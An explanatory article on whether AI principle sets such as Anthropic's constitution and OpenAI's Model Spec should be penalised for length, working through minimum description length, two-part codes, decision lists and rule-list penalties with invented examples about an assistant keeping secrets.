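# Simplicity priors and description-length penalties for AI principle sets

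## Principle sets, hard cases and the appeal of brevity

A principle set is a written list of instructions meant to govern how an AI system behaves, or how it judges the work of other systems. It can be one line in a prompt that tells a language model to prefer the more polite of two answers, or a document as long as a short book. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its principle set a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec.

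Principle sets tend to grow, because each case that a rule handles badly is a reason to add another clause. Some researchers have responded by penalizing length. Between two sets that do about equally well, they prefer the one with fewer words, rules or exceptions. The idea comes from statistics and information theory, where a preference for short descriptions has exact forms and is supported by some theorems. It is less clear how much of this applies to principles about right and wrong.

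### Who writes principle sets, and what for

Company employees write the best-known principle sets. According to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents used to shape a model in training. The preface to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names the philosopher Amanda Askell as primary author and Joe Carlsmith as the writer of significant parts, and credits several Claude models with contributions. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves each update (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

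A language model can write the principles instead of a person. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) gave a language model pairs of answers, noting which one people had preferred in each pair, and had it propose principles that would explain those choices.

Developers can use such a text in training or as an instruction that the model reads before it answers. Joe Carlsmith, in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, thought the use in training was more important. A developer can have a model write example conversations that fit the principles and then train on them. The developer can also give a judging model the principles and two candidate answers to the same question, and have it choose the answer that fits better. Training on many thousands of these choices moves the system towards the kind of answer the judging model chooses. Anthropic's researchers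 introduced a method of this sort in 2022 under the name constitutional AI.

Judging can also be used on its own to test a finished system. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite of scenarios that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

Each of these uses needs an executor, which turns the text into a decision on a particular case. The executor can be a person, a model, or in simple settings a formula. The same text can lead to different decisions with different executors.

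### How a rule collects exceptions

Here is an invented example. An AI assistant talks with many people who know one another, and its drafters give it one rule about secrets: *Keep what people tell you in confidence.*

A teenager tells the assistant that she has swallowed a large dose of painkillers and begs it to say nothing. Her father asks whether it knows why she looks ill. This is a hard case, a situation in which principles conflict or seem to give the wrong answer. The drafters put it to a panel of reviewers, who say that the assistant should tell him. Their recorded judgement is the verdict for the case, and the drafters add an exception: *unless silence endangers someone's life.*

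Next, a woman confides that she is pregnant and announces it to the whole family a week later. Her brother asks the assistant for the due date, and the assistant refuses to discuss the matter. The panel finds this silly. The rule gains another clause: *or the person has since made the matter public.*

Then the treasurer of a tennis club admits to the assistant that he has been taking money from the club's account, and a committee member asks where the money went. The panel says to tell her. The drafters, in a hurry, write: *or the secret concerns money missing from a club.*

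The rule has grown from seven words to thirty. Each amendment addressed a real complaint, and no one set out to write a long rule. A computer scientist might write the result as a decision list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies determines the outcome.

OpenAI describes its own practice in much the same way. It updates the Model Spec when the public reports confusing wording or edge cases, when staff find ambiguities in testing, when policies change, and when new products raise new questions. OpenAI says it expects the document to expand.

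### How long published guidance has become

OpenAI's Model Spec has already expanded. Press coverage in February 2025 put the first version, from 2024, at around ten pages and its successor at 63. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has about 240,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, including sample exchanges.

Claude's constitution, released in January 2026, is over 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. That is more than ten times the length of the system prompt, or standing instructions, that Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.5. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, gives the length as 84 pages. The previous constitution was basically a list of separate principles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*.

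Revisions also remove text. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and retired most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the style of an answer should suit the individual user. The same revision added material on the use of context and on human oversight, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports from the changelog. Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. An earlier Spec advised models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, and OpenAI says that its models now learn to do so in training.

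Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that in many of the new examples, several considerations already lead to the same answer, so readers learn little about what the Spec requires when those considerations conflict. If he is right, those examples make the Spec longer without deciding any hard cases.

OpenAI considers whether a capable enough model could work from a short list of goals, such as "be helpful and safe", instead of a long text. It grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is easy to define. The company argues that this doesn't work elsewhere, because what counts as helpful and safe depends on value judgements that intelligence alone does not supply. A four-word rule would also leave the public unable to debate where the boundaries of refusal lie, because only the model would have drawn them.

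### Overfitting

The secrets example can be extended with invented figures. The drafters have verdicts on 100 cases, of which five involve danger to someone's life and eight involve a secret that is already out. They amend the rule until they are happy with it, then collect verdicts on 100 new cases that they did not look at while writing.

| Version of the rule | Correct on the 100 sampled cases | Correct on 100 new cases |
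|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 78 | 77 |
| Exceptions for danger to life and for secrets already public | 91 | 89 |
| Those two, plus money missing from a club | 92 | 88 |
| Those three, plus eight more, each written for one case | 100 | 81 |

The middle column gives accuracy on the sample, and the right-hand column gives held-out accuracy, the share of verdicts that a principle set predicts correctly on cases its writers did not use. Accuracy on the sample rises with every amendment and reaches 100 per cent, but held-out accuracy peaks at two exceptions and then falls. This is overfitting, in which a principle set matches the sampled verdicts so closely that its accuracy on new cases drops.

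The clause about the tennis club shows how this happens. In one new case, a club member noticed a shortfall, covered it from her own savings, and asked the assistant to keep that secret. Because her secret concerns money missing from a club, the assistant reveals it, and the panel objects. The clause also fails to cover a bursar who steals from a school. The drafters had focused on the club, a feature of the one case in front of them, and missed the feature that had mattered to the panel, presumably the theft.

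Mistaken verdicts make this problem worse. One of the nine errors that remain after the two sensible exceptions may have come from a reviewer who misread the question. An exception written to match that verdict would build the reviewer's mistake into the rule, which would then give wrong answers in later cases.

The standard precaution is to hold back some verdicts for testing. In their test on general human preferences, Findeis and colleagues drew 65 pairs of answers for writing principles and a separate 65 for scoring them in each run. This precaution does not reveal moral mistakes that the reviewers share, because the held-out verdicts come from the same kind of people as the sampled ones. A rule that reproduces such a mistake scores well on both sets.

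### What "shorter is better" can mean

In the table, the shorter rule, with two exceptions, does better than the one with eleven, but "better" could mean any of the following.

- The shorter set predicts human verdicts better. This is a claim about held-out accuracy, and anyone with enough fresh verdicts can check it by counting.
- The shorter set is easier to apply. This is a claim about executors: whether they take every clause into account, and whether two of them reach the same decision on the same case.
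- The shorter set is more likely to be morally correct, in the sense of giving the answers that are in fact right. Nobody has a list of right answers to count against, so support for this claim has to come largely from argument.

A short rule can predict reviewers' verdicts well and still be wrong. Suppose the reviewers all come from a town where people think a wife should have no secrets from her husband. The rule *Tell a husband whatever his wife confides* is short, and any executor can follow it. It will predict the town's verdicts on new cases extremely well, but it is wrong, and a drafter who corrected it would lose held-out accuracy.

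How easy a rule is to apply also doesn't determine how well it predicts. *Never repeat anything* is very easy to apply, but it fails in the case of the girl with the painkillers. *Do what a thoughtful friend would do* has seven words, the same as the original rule on secrets, yet two clerks applying it would often disagree. A capable language model might do rather well with it. Carlsmith holds that current models have a good grasp of moral common sense, and that forcing them to follow someone's explicit moral system can make their behaviour worse. If so, the short rule would work mostly because of what the model already knows.

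Sometimes extra text makes a set easier to apply. OpenAI gives the example of whether a model asked for computer code should explain the code or simply deliver something that runs. The model could in theory work out the answer from higher principles, but OpenAI says that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes the response harder for people to predict. The Spec therefore contains defaults for such cases, which users can override. Under a length penalty, each of these defaults worsens the set's score.

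### Ways to charge for length

Proposals to penalise long principle sets take several forms.

- A cap limits the number of rules: Findeis and colleagues look for the set of at most *n* principles that best reproduces the recorded preferences, with *n* chosen in advance.
- A cost per word or per rule takes something off a set's accuracy score for each word or rule it contains.
- A prior probability, here a simplicity prior, assigns every possible set a probability before anyone has seen a case, with more for simpler sets, so that a complicated set needs stronger evidence to overtake a simple one.
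- A filter throws out rules that rarely apply, and the default in the algorithm of Findeis and colleagues drops any principle relevant to less than 10 per cent of the data.

Subtracting two points from the sampled score for each exception gives the four versions in the table scores of 78, 87, 86 and 78. The drafters then choose the rule with two exceptions, which is also the best on new cases, without needing any new verdicts. This makes a penalty attractive where verdicts are hard to get, since a drafter with plenty of new cases could pick the set that does best on them.

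The choice of rule depends on the penalty for each exception. At half a point per exception the scores are 78, 90, 90.5 and 94.5, and the overfitted rule with eleven exceptions wins. At seven points the bare rule wins, and the assistant says nothing about the overdose. In this example any penalty between 1 and 6.5 points gives the best choice, but the drafters could not have known that from the sample. A two-part code is an attempt to set the penalty in a principled way, by measuring the rules and their mistakes in the same unit.

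The filter raises a different worry, because it measures how often a rule applies and not how much depends on the rule when it does. Findeis and colleagues use theirs to remove overly specific principles that do not generalise, which is a sensible aim. But danger to life came up in 5 of the 100 sampled cases and secrets already public in 8, so a 10 per cent threshold would remove both of the good exceptions.

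The size of a description-length penalty also depends on whether it counts rules or words. Anthropic says that, as it currently understands training, good judgement with a minimal set of well-understood rules tends to generalise better than rules imposed without explanation. Its example is a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. Such a model might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. So the company keeps absolute prohibitions few and devotes most of its 84-page document to reasons. A penalty per rule would be small for this document, but a penalty per word would be among the largest for any published principle set.

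## Measuring the length of a principle set

Drafters who want to penalize a principle set for its length must first decide what to count, and they have at least four options. They can count words, or the tokens a language model splits them into. They can count rules, meaning separate instructions. They can count exceptions, the clauses that change or withdraw a rule for some of the cases it covers. Or they can agree on a code, a fixed way of turning any principle set into a string of 0s and 1s, and count the bits.

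Philosophers of science have the same problem with theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry describes elegance as the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, but the two can conflict, since a theory can easily have few principles that are all long.

### Where the four measures disagree

Counting bits requires a code, and this example uses a small invented one. Before looking at any cases, the drafters of the secrets rule write a numbered list of 1,024 situations (someone asks for secrecy, a life is in danger, two people are quarrelling) and a numbered list of 32 instructions (keep quiet, tell, stay neutral). Ten bits can form 1,024 different strings, so ten bits identify one situation, and five bits identify one instruction. A simple rule names one situation and one instruction, so it takes 15 bits. A simple exception has the same form and also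 takes 15 bits. Each further situation adds ten bits. The totals below leave out the few bits that mark where a clause ends.

| Text | Words | Rules | Exceptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep secrets. Pass on messages. Never take sides in a quarrel.* | 11 | 3 | 0 | 45 |
| *Keep secrets, pass on messages and never take sides in a quarrel.* | 12 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| *Keep what people tell you in confidence, unless silence endangers someone's life or the person has since made the matter public.* | 21 | 1 | 2 | 45 |
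| *Honour reasonable requests for secrecy.* | 5 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

The first two texts require the same conduct. Merging the three sentences removes two rules from the count and adds a word. Something similar can happen when a language model drafts the principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that sets a constitution's size by its number of principles. It groups similar candidate principles into clusters and has a language model summarise each cluster. When the model summarised all of a large cluster, some of the principles were overly long and merely listed details, yet each still counted as one principle. The researchers therefore had the model summarise only the five candidates nearest the cluster's centre.

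The last two texts differ in another way. An executor can reach the same decisions from *Honour reasonable requests for secrecy* as from the 21-word version if it decides for itself that requests to hide an overdose or last week's family announcement are unreasonable. Both exceptions still apply, but they now depend on how the executor interprets "reasonable", which none of the four counts measures. Even the count in bits falls, because "the request is reasonable" takes up one line in the list of situations, like any other.

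*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the principles produced by the method of Findeis and colleagues were so narrow that they hardly ever applied. The broader ones tended to be vague, which in effect left the decision to the executor. In the extreme case, the set is a single general principle. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the researchers who developed constitutional AI tested models that had only one, roughly that the AI should do what is "good for humanity". That principle has no exceptions, and the reader has to do nearly all the work of applying it.

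### Learning as compression

Unlike the other counts, bits let a drafter measure a principle set's mistakes in the same unit as its length and add the two. This idea goes back to the engineer Jorma Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed to have produced them, and Rissanen proposed choosing the model that makes the description shortest. Statisticians call this the minimum description length (MDL) principle.

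In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates the principle with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. If a sequence just repeats 0001, a one-line program can print it. If it comes from tossing a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly have to spell out every toss. Any regularity in the data allows a shorter description, so someone who finds a much shorter description has learned something about the data.

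Verdicts fit this scheme if we think of them as a message. Suppose two people hold the same list of 400 hard cases. Only the first has the panel's verdicts, each of them a yes or a no, and she must send them to the second in as few bits as possible. She could send the verdicts one by one, for 400 bits. Or she could send a principle set, followed by a list of the cases where it gives the wrong answer. The receiver applies the principles, reverses the answer in each listed case, and has every verdict. (He must apply the principles exactly as she does, so the two need the same executor.) The length of this message is

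L(principles) + L(errors given principles)

and it is the two-part code. A crude set leaves a long list of errors. A set with a clause for every odd case leaves no errors but takes many bits to write down. MDL tells the drafter to choose the set with the smallest total.

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, used this story of a sender and a receiver to choose decision trees, which are charts of successive questions that end in an answer. They point out that nobody actually needs to send a message, and that the aim is accuracy on new cases.

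Two-part codes are not the shortest known codes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls them generally suboptimal, and Rissanen himself later moved to codes that never write the model down separately. People who draft principles want the model written down, though. *Seqret* (2025), a method for finding sets of rules in sequences of events, uses the two-part form for the same reason.

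### Why a code length is a probability

Grünwald works only with prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If principle sets a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the string 010 can only mean a followed by b. If c had the codeword 01 instead, the same string could mean a then b, or c then a.

This condition limits the supply of short codewords. Once a has the codeword 0, no other codeword may begin with 0, so half of all possible strings are gone. The codeword 10 takes up a quarter of them and 11 takes up the last quarter. Nothing remains for a fourth principle set unless one of the three accepts a longer codeword. In general a codeword of L bits takes up a share of 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than the whole:

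the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all x is at most 1

By the Kraft inequality, the values 2^(−L(x)) for any prefix code add up to at most one, where L(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for item x. They can therefore serve as probabilities, P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), with shorter codewords corresponding to higher probabilities. Conversely, for any probability distribution P there is a prefix code in which each item x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number.

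A drafter who chooses a code therefore also chooses a simplicity prior, even if she didn't mean to. A principle set that takes 60 bits gets a prior probability of 2^(−60), and one that takes 260 bits starts out 2^200 times less probable. Adding code lengths is the same as multiplying probabilities, and Quinlan and Rivest show that the set with the smallest two-part total is also the one that Bayes' theorem makes most probable after the cases come in. They thought the main contribution of MDL was that people find it easier to think about coding a tree than about assigning it a probability. Subtracting a length penalty measured in bits is equivalent to assigning a simplicity prior.

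On Grünwald's account, MDL does not show that shorter principle sets are more likely to be true. Someone can use a code without believing that the data came from the matching probability distribution, or that any such distribution exists. Grünwald describes the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, and a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. An MDL score therefore bears on the first of the three claims about short sets, the one about predicting verdicts, but not on the claim about moral correctness.

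The argument also requires a code that is fixed before the verdicts are known and does not change with the number of cases. Someone who has seen the verdicts can make her favourite principle set the shortest by designing a code that gives it the codeword 1. Grünwald shows that if statisticians could pick a new code for each sample size, they could always pick one that describes the best-fitting model as briefly as its rivals, and they would overfit at every sample size. Many codes meet both conditions, and on small samples they can favour different principle sets, which is a serious difficulty for written principles in particular. Quinlan and Rivest warn that an inefficient code for the rules overstates their length and yields sets that are too small, while an inefficient code for errors yields sets that are too large.

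### Sets A and B

To use the two-part code we still need the cost of a list of errors. With n cases and k errors, the sender first says how many errors there are, which takes at most log₂(n + 1) bits. The receiver then knows that the errors form one of the possible selections of k cases out of n, and the sender needs the logarithm of the number of such selections to say which. The total is close to n × H(k/n), where

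H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the principles are always right. It is 1 when they are right half the time, and in that case listing the errors takes as many bits as listing the verdicts. The approximation runs slightly low. In the example below it misses about five bits for each set at 400 cases, which does not change the comparison.

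Set A, an invented example, has four simple rules. It takes 60 bits and gives the wrong answer in 12 per cent of cases. Set B adds eight exceptions to those rules. Each exception names two situations and an instruction and takes 25 bits, so set B takes 260 bits in total. It gives the wrong answer in 4 per cent of cases.

| Cases | Set A: principles + errors | Set B: principles + errors | Shorter total |
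|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 + 212 = 272 | 260 + 97 = 357 | A |
| 700 | 60 + 371 = 431 | 260 + 170 = 430 | B, by one bit |
| 10,000 | 60 + 5,294 = 5,354 | 260 + 2,423 = 2,683 | B |

With 400 cases, the drafter should choose set A, even though set B gets 32 more verdicts right. With 10,000 cases, she should choose set B, whose message is half as long. Encoding the errors takes 0.529 bits per case under A and 0.242 under B, so B saves 0.287 bits per case and makes up for the 200 bits its exceptions add after about 700 cases.

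The two sets and their error rates are the same in the first row and the last, and only the amount of evidence differs. MDL weighs a set's length against its mistakes in the sample, so the length it favours depends on how many verdicts there are. As verdicts accumulate, a smaller improvement in error rate is enough to justify the same added length. Grünwald gives the example of a curve that no polynomial matches exactly, for which MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree as the data grow. A company that applied this reasoning to its principles should expect them to grow for as long as it keeps collecting hard cases and the new clauses keep correcting errors.

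A penalty in points of accuracy behaves differently, because a fixed number of points represents more verdicts as the sample grows. Under the penalty of two points per exception that worked well for the secrets rule, set A scores 88 and set B scores 96 minus 16, which is 80. Set A wins with 400 cases and still wins with 10,000 or a million, so this penalty does have an ideal length built into it.

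Other penalties in statistics fall in between. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, adds a penalty of half the logarithm of the sample size for each adjustable number in a model. The older Akaike information criterion adds one unit for each, whatever the sample size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion by the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober that the two need not conflict, since the Akaike criterion may be suited to finding models that predict accurately and the Bayesian one to finding models that are probably true. If so, a drafter has to decide which of these goals she has before choosing a penalty.

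### What an exception has to save

Quinlan and Rivest first grow a decision tree as far as it will go, even if this lengthens the message. Then they prune it back from the tips, removing each question whose removal shortens the total message. A single exception to a principle can be tested the same way, by checking whether removing it shortens the total message.

Set A gets 12 per cent of verdicts wrong. At that error rate, correcting one error saves about 2.9 bits, so a 25-bit exception must correct at least nine more verdicts than it spoils to be worth adding. This threshold is the same for a sample of 400 cases as for one of 10,000. Each exception in set B corrects one case in every hundred, which is four errors in the small sample and a hundred in the large one, so the preferred set switches from A to B as the sample grows.

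Each error takes more bits to record as errors become rarer, because a rare error is harder to locate. Near set B's error rate of 4 per cent, each one takes about 4.6 bits, so another 25-bit clause is justified if it corrects at least six errors. Listing a single odd verdict as an error still takes far fewer bits than writing it into the rules. If the verdict was a reviewer's mistake, this is what we want, because the mistake stays out of the principle set.

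A drafter can also adopt only some of the eight exceptions. Suppose that with 400 cases, one exception corrects 18 of the 32 errors and the other seven correct two each. Set A with only the first exception takes 85 bits, and the 14 remaining errors take another 154. The total of 239 bits is shorter than the total for either A or B.

With very little evidence, even the best clause may add more bits than it saves. Quinlan and Rivest tried their method on a table of 14 Saturday mornings, each labelled suitable or unsuitable for an unspecified activity. A tree with questions about the outlook, humidity and wind classified all 14 correctly. Describing the tree took 18.2 bits and recording that it made no errors took another 5.6, for a total of 23.8, while sending the 14 answers directly would take 14. Their method instead produced a tree with no questions, which labelled every morning "suitable".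 They thought this was right for such a small table.

The drafters had verdicts on 100 cases, and the secrets rule without exceptions got 22 of them wrong. The exception for secrets already public corrects eight of those errors, and the exception for danger to life corrects five. Each exception adds 15 bits in the invented code.

- The bare rule costs 15 bits, plus 76.0 for its errors, which comes to 91.0.
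- With the exception for public secrets the total is 30 plus 58.4, or 88.4.
- With both exceptions the total is 45 plus 43.6, or 88.6.

The exception for public secrets saves more bits than it adds. The exception for danger to life adds 15 bits and saves 14.8, so a drafter who followed the two-part code would strike it out, and the assistant would keep quiet about the overdose. The method correctly rejects the clause about the tennis club, which adds 25 bits and saves about three, and it would have kept the clause about danger to life if there had been twice as many verdicts at the same rates. The mistake arises because the code counts a wrong verdict about a pregnancy announcement and a wrong verdict about a poisoned teenager as one error each.

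Quinlan and Rivest allow counting an especially representative case more than once, which would help here. Counting each of the five life-and-death cases twice would raise the saving to about 27 bits. They also tried multiplying the whole error part by a constant. On a data set called Endgame, plain MDL gave a tree with 15 leaves and an error rate of 17.9 per cent on new cases, against 13.6 per cent for a rival method with much larger trees. Doubling the error part lowered MDL's error rate to 11.5 per cent. On another data set, LED, doubling it made no real difference. They admit they have little theory to justify any multiplier other than one.

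Later work has not removed the need for adjustment. In *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, Quinlan (1995) developed a new encoding that had similar benefits to an ad hoc penalty he had used before, and reported a small but useful gain in accuracy across 25 data sets. The multiplier would matter much more for moral principles, because someone has to decide how much a poisoning should count relative to a pregnancy announcement, and the encoding doesn't determine that.

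### What each cost encourages an author to do

Authors who know how a penalty works will write to suit it. Under a per-word penalty, the easiest things to cut are the reasons and examples, which take up most of a document like Anthropic's and seldom change what a rule literally requires. Exceptions are the next easiest. An author can shorten a rule from 21 words to five by writing "reasonable" and trusting the executor to understand the intent. Merging rules doesn't help, since the merged sentence in the table is one word longer than the three separate sentences combined.

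A penalty on the number of rules does not penalize reasons or examples, or exceptions written into a rule's own sentence. It therefore encourages joining rules with "and" and choosing principles broad enough to cover many cases. Clifford and colleagues cap their constitutions at 30 principles. They add one principle at a time, choosing whichever most improves the accuracy of a majority vote on the training cases, which favours principles that correct one another's errors. This method does not limit the length of each principle.

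Measuring length in bits gives no reward for merging sentences, because the code takes the same number of bits either way. It rewards authors who describe cases in terms that the code already provides, and an odd combination such as missing money plus a club takes many bits. It does not remove the appeal of "reasonable". If the list of situations contains such a word, an author can use it for ten bits, and only the second part of the total can show whether using it made the whole description shorter. An executor that misjudges what is reasonable produces errors, which the second part must list. An executor that judges well produces few, and for that executor the five-word rule is the better description of the verdicts.

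A penalty per exception is the easiest to avoid. An author can replace the exception *unless silence endangers someone's life* with a separate rule, *If someone's life is in danger, tell a person who can help.* This removes one exception and adds one rule, while the length in bits stays the same. But the text no longer settles the case of the girl with the painkillers. One rule requires the assistant to keep her secret and the other requires it to speak, and without the word "unless", the text doesn't specify which rule comes first.

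## Exceptions as ordered rules

A decision list settles conflicts between rules by putting them in order. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) defines it as a sequence of tests, each paired with a yes-or-no answer. A test is one condition, such as "someone's life is at risk", or several conditions joined by "and", up to a fixed maximum of k. The first test that a case passes determines its answer. Every case passes the last test, so the answer paired with that test is the default.

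### Exceptions go first

Rivest suggests thinking of a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, in which the exceptions come early and the more general patterns late. The drafters' rule about secrets, with its two good exceptions, turns into this list:

1. If someone's life is at risk, tell.
2. If the person has since made the matter public, tell.
3. Otherwise, keep quiet.

The general rule, *keep quiet*, comes first in the English sentence but last in the list. If the drafters had put it first in the list too, it would cover every case and neither exception would ever apply.

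An exception to an exception goes higher still. Suppose a man is hiding from his brother, who has threatened to kill him, and he confides his address to the assistant. The brother asks for it. Someone's life is at risk, so under line 1 the assistant hands over the address. The drafters can prevent this with a new line at the top: *If the person asking is the source of the danger, keep quiet.*

Putting the most specific rule first works when one rule's test covers only cases that the other's also covers. Often the tests only overlap. "Someone's life is at risk" and "a court has forbidden disclosure" can both hold in one case, but neither is a special version of the other, so the drafters must decide which goes first. Both orders have the same number of words, rules and exceptions, and the same number of bits in the invented code, so a length penalty cannot help them choose. They need verdicts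 on cases where both tests hold.

Clifford and colleagues tested a "priority vote", which ranks AI principles by their accuracy on the training comparisons and lets the highest-ranked principle that applies decide. With their first batch of principles, this method reproduced 60.1 per cent of held-out preferences, while a language model that could weigh the same principles freely reproduced 64.5 per cent. After the researchers refined the principles, the figures were 62.5 and 65.5 per cent, each with a margin of about two points. The fixed order did somewhat worse, but a careful drafter would not order principles by accuracy, because that could easily put a rare exception below the rule it qualifies.

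### Learning a list from verdicts

Rivest also gave an algorithm that builds a list from a sample of verdicts. It looks for a list that reproduces all of them.

1. If no cases remain, stop.
2. Go through the permitted tests until you find one for which all the remaining cases that pass it have the same verdict. If there is no such test, report that no list of this kind fits, and stop.
3. Write down that test, paired with that verdict, as the next line of the list.
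4. Delete the cases that passed the test, and return to step 1.

Suppose an assistant knows three facts about a secret, and a panel has judged every combination of them.

| Consent given | Life at risk | Police asking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | disclose |
| yes | yes | no | disclose |
| yes | no | yes | disclose |
| yes | no | no | disclose |
| no | yes | yes | disclose |
| no | yes | no | disclose |
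| no | no | yes | keep quiet |
| no | no | no | keep quiet |

Suppose each test uses a single fact. All four cases with consent have the verdict "disclose", so the first rule is *if there is consent, disclose*. Of the remaining four cases, the two with a life at risk also have the verdict "disclose", so the second rule is *if a life is at risk, disclose*. The last two cases have the verdict "keep quiet", which becomes the default. These two rules and the default reproduce all eight verdicts.

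The algorithm is greedy, so it accepts the first line that works and never revises that choice. This does not prevent it from finding a fitting list, because a list that fits all the cases also fits any subset of them. If a fitting list exists at the start, one still exists after each step deletes some cases.

The algorithm guarantees a list that fits, but the list may be longer than necessary. If tests may join two conditions, one rule is enough for the eight cases: *if there is no consent and no life at risk, keep quiet*, with disclosure as the default. Rivest suggests aiming for a short list by choosing, at each step, the test that accounts for the most cases. That doesn't produce the shortest list here, because consent accounts for four cases and the two-condition test for only two, so the algorithm chooses consent and ends up with two rules. Finding the shortest list that fits is NP-hard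 in general, so no known method is fast on every sample.

If a reviewer misreads the seventh case, the record will wrongly show that the panel approves of telling the police even without consent or danger. The algorithm starts as before, but the last two cases now disagree, so it adds a third rule, *if the police are asking, disclose*, because of the reviewer's mistake. Rivest's algorithm has to reproduce every verdict it is given, and he listed learning from erroneous verdicts among the open problems.

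### How many verdicts a learner needs

Without a limit on the size of tests, the algorithm can fit the sample trivially by giving each case its own line, which makes the list as long as the data. Rivest calls such lists uninteresting and warns that long answers may predict future data poorly.

Limiting each test to k conditions limits the number of possible lists. If there are M permitted tests, each can be missing from the list, paired with yes, or paired with no, and the lines can stand in any order. There are therefore at most

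3^M × M!

lists. With 20 facts and one condition per test, M is 41, made up of the 20 facts, their 20 negations and the test that every case passes. The formula gives about 2^230 lists, so 230 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. An arbitrary table of verdicts for every combination of 20 facts would take more than a million bits.

Rivest uses this count to show that a moderate sample is enough. Suppose a list gives the wrong answer in more than a share ε of all cases. The chance that it still fits m cases drawn at random is less than (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying by N, the number of lists, gives an upper limit on the chance that any list this bad fits the whole sample. The limit is at most δ once

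m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With 20 facts and one condition per test, 1,621 verdicts are enough to be 95 per cent confident that any list that fits them all is wrong in at most 10 per cent of new cases. Allowing two conditions per test raises the number to roughly 55,000. For any fixed limit k on conditions per test, the number of verdicts needed grows as a power of the number of facts, while the number of combinations of facts doubles with each new fact.

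The result assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample and that some permitted list gives the right verdict every time. It applies to every list that fits the sample, so it gives no reason to prefer a short list to a long one.

Lists with tests of at most k conditions can also reproduce any decision tree up to k questions deep. Rivest claimed that they can express more functions than two older kinds of logical formula combined. In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) found that his proof relied on a false claim, but they proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

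### A penalty for each rule

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, do not require a perfect fit. They give each list the score

share of verdicts it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

and look for the list with the lowest score. The default does not count as a rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule costs as much as getting another 1 per cent of the cases wrong. The invented penalty of two points per exception has the same form, with λ at 0.02.

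The program CORELS extends partial lists one rule at a time. For each partial list, it adds the mistakes made by the rules to their penalty. Further rules cannot reduce this sum. If the sum is at least as high as the score of the best complete list found so far, the program discards the partial list and every list that begins with it. When no lists are left to try, the best list found provably has the lowest possible score.

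On data from Broward County, Florida, the program found a list of three rules that uses age, sex and prior offences to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. Such lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary prediction tool. For that task, the researchers could keep the list very short without losing accuracy.

The eight secrets show what the penalty does to a mistaken verdict. Each test again looks at a single fact.

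| List | Score on the original verdicts | Score with one verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| Disclose if consent or life at risk, otherwise keep quiet (two rules) | 2λ | 1/8 + 2λ |
| The same, and also disclose if the police are asking (three rules) | 1/8 + 3λ | 3λ |

On the original verdicts, the two-rule list has the lowest score until 2λ reaches 2/8, at λ = 1/8. Above that, the best list has no rules and the assistant discloses everything. A one-rule list is never best, because *if there is consent, disclose* on its own leaves two errors with either default.

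With the flipped verdict, the three-rule list, which reproduces the reviewer's error, is best when λ is below 1/24. For any larger λ, "always disclose" is best. The correct two-rule list is never best, because it makes one mistake, the same number as "always disclose", and has a larger penalty. A drafter therefore can't recover it by tuning λ on this sample.

More verdicts on the same cases would help. Suppose ten reviewers judge each of the eight cases and one of them misreads the police case. Angelino and colleagues point out that when cases with identical facts have opposite verdicts, every list makes at least as many mistakes as there are minority verdicts. One mistake out of 80 is therefore unavoidable, and the police rule would raise the total to nine. The correct list scores 1/80 + 2λ and "always disclose" scores 19/80, so the correct list has the lower score for any λ below 9/80,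 which is almost the limit for the clean verdicts. But hard cases seldom repeat exactly, so a drafter who wants this protection needs several reviewers for each case.

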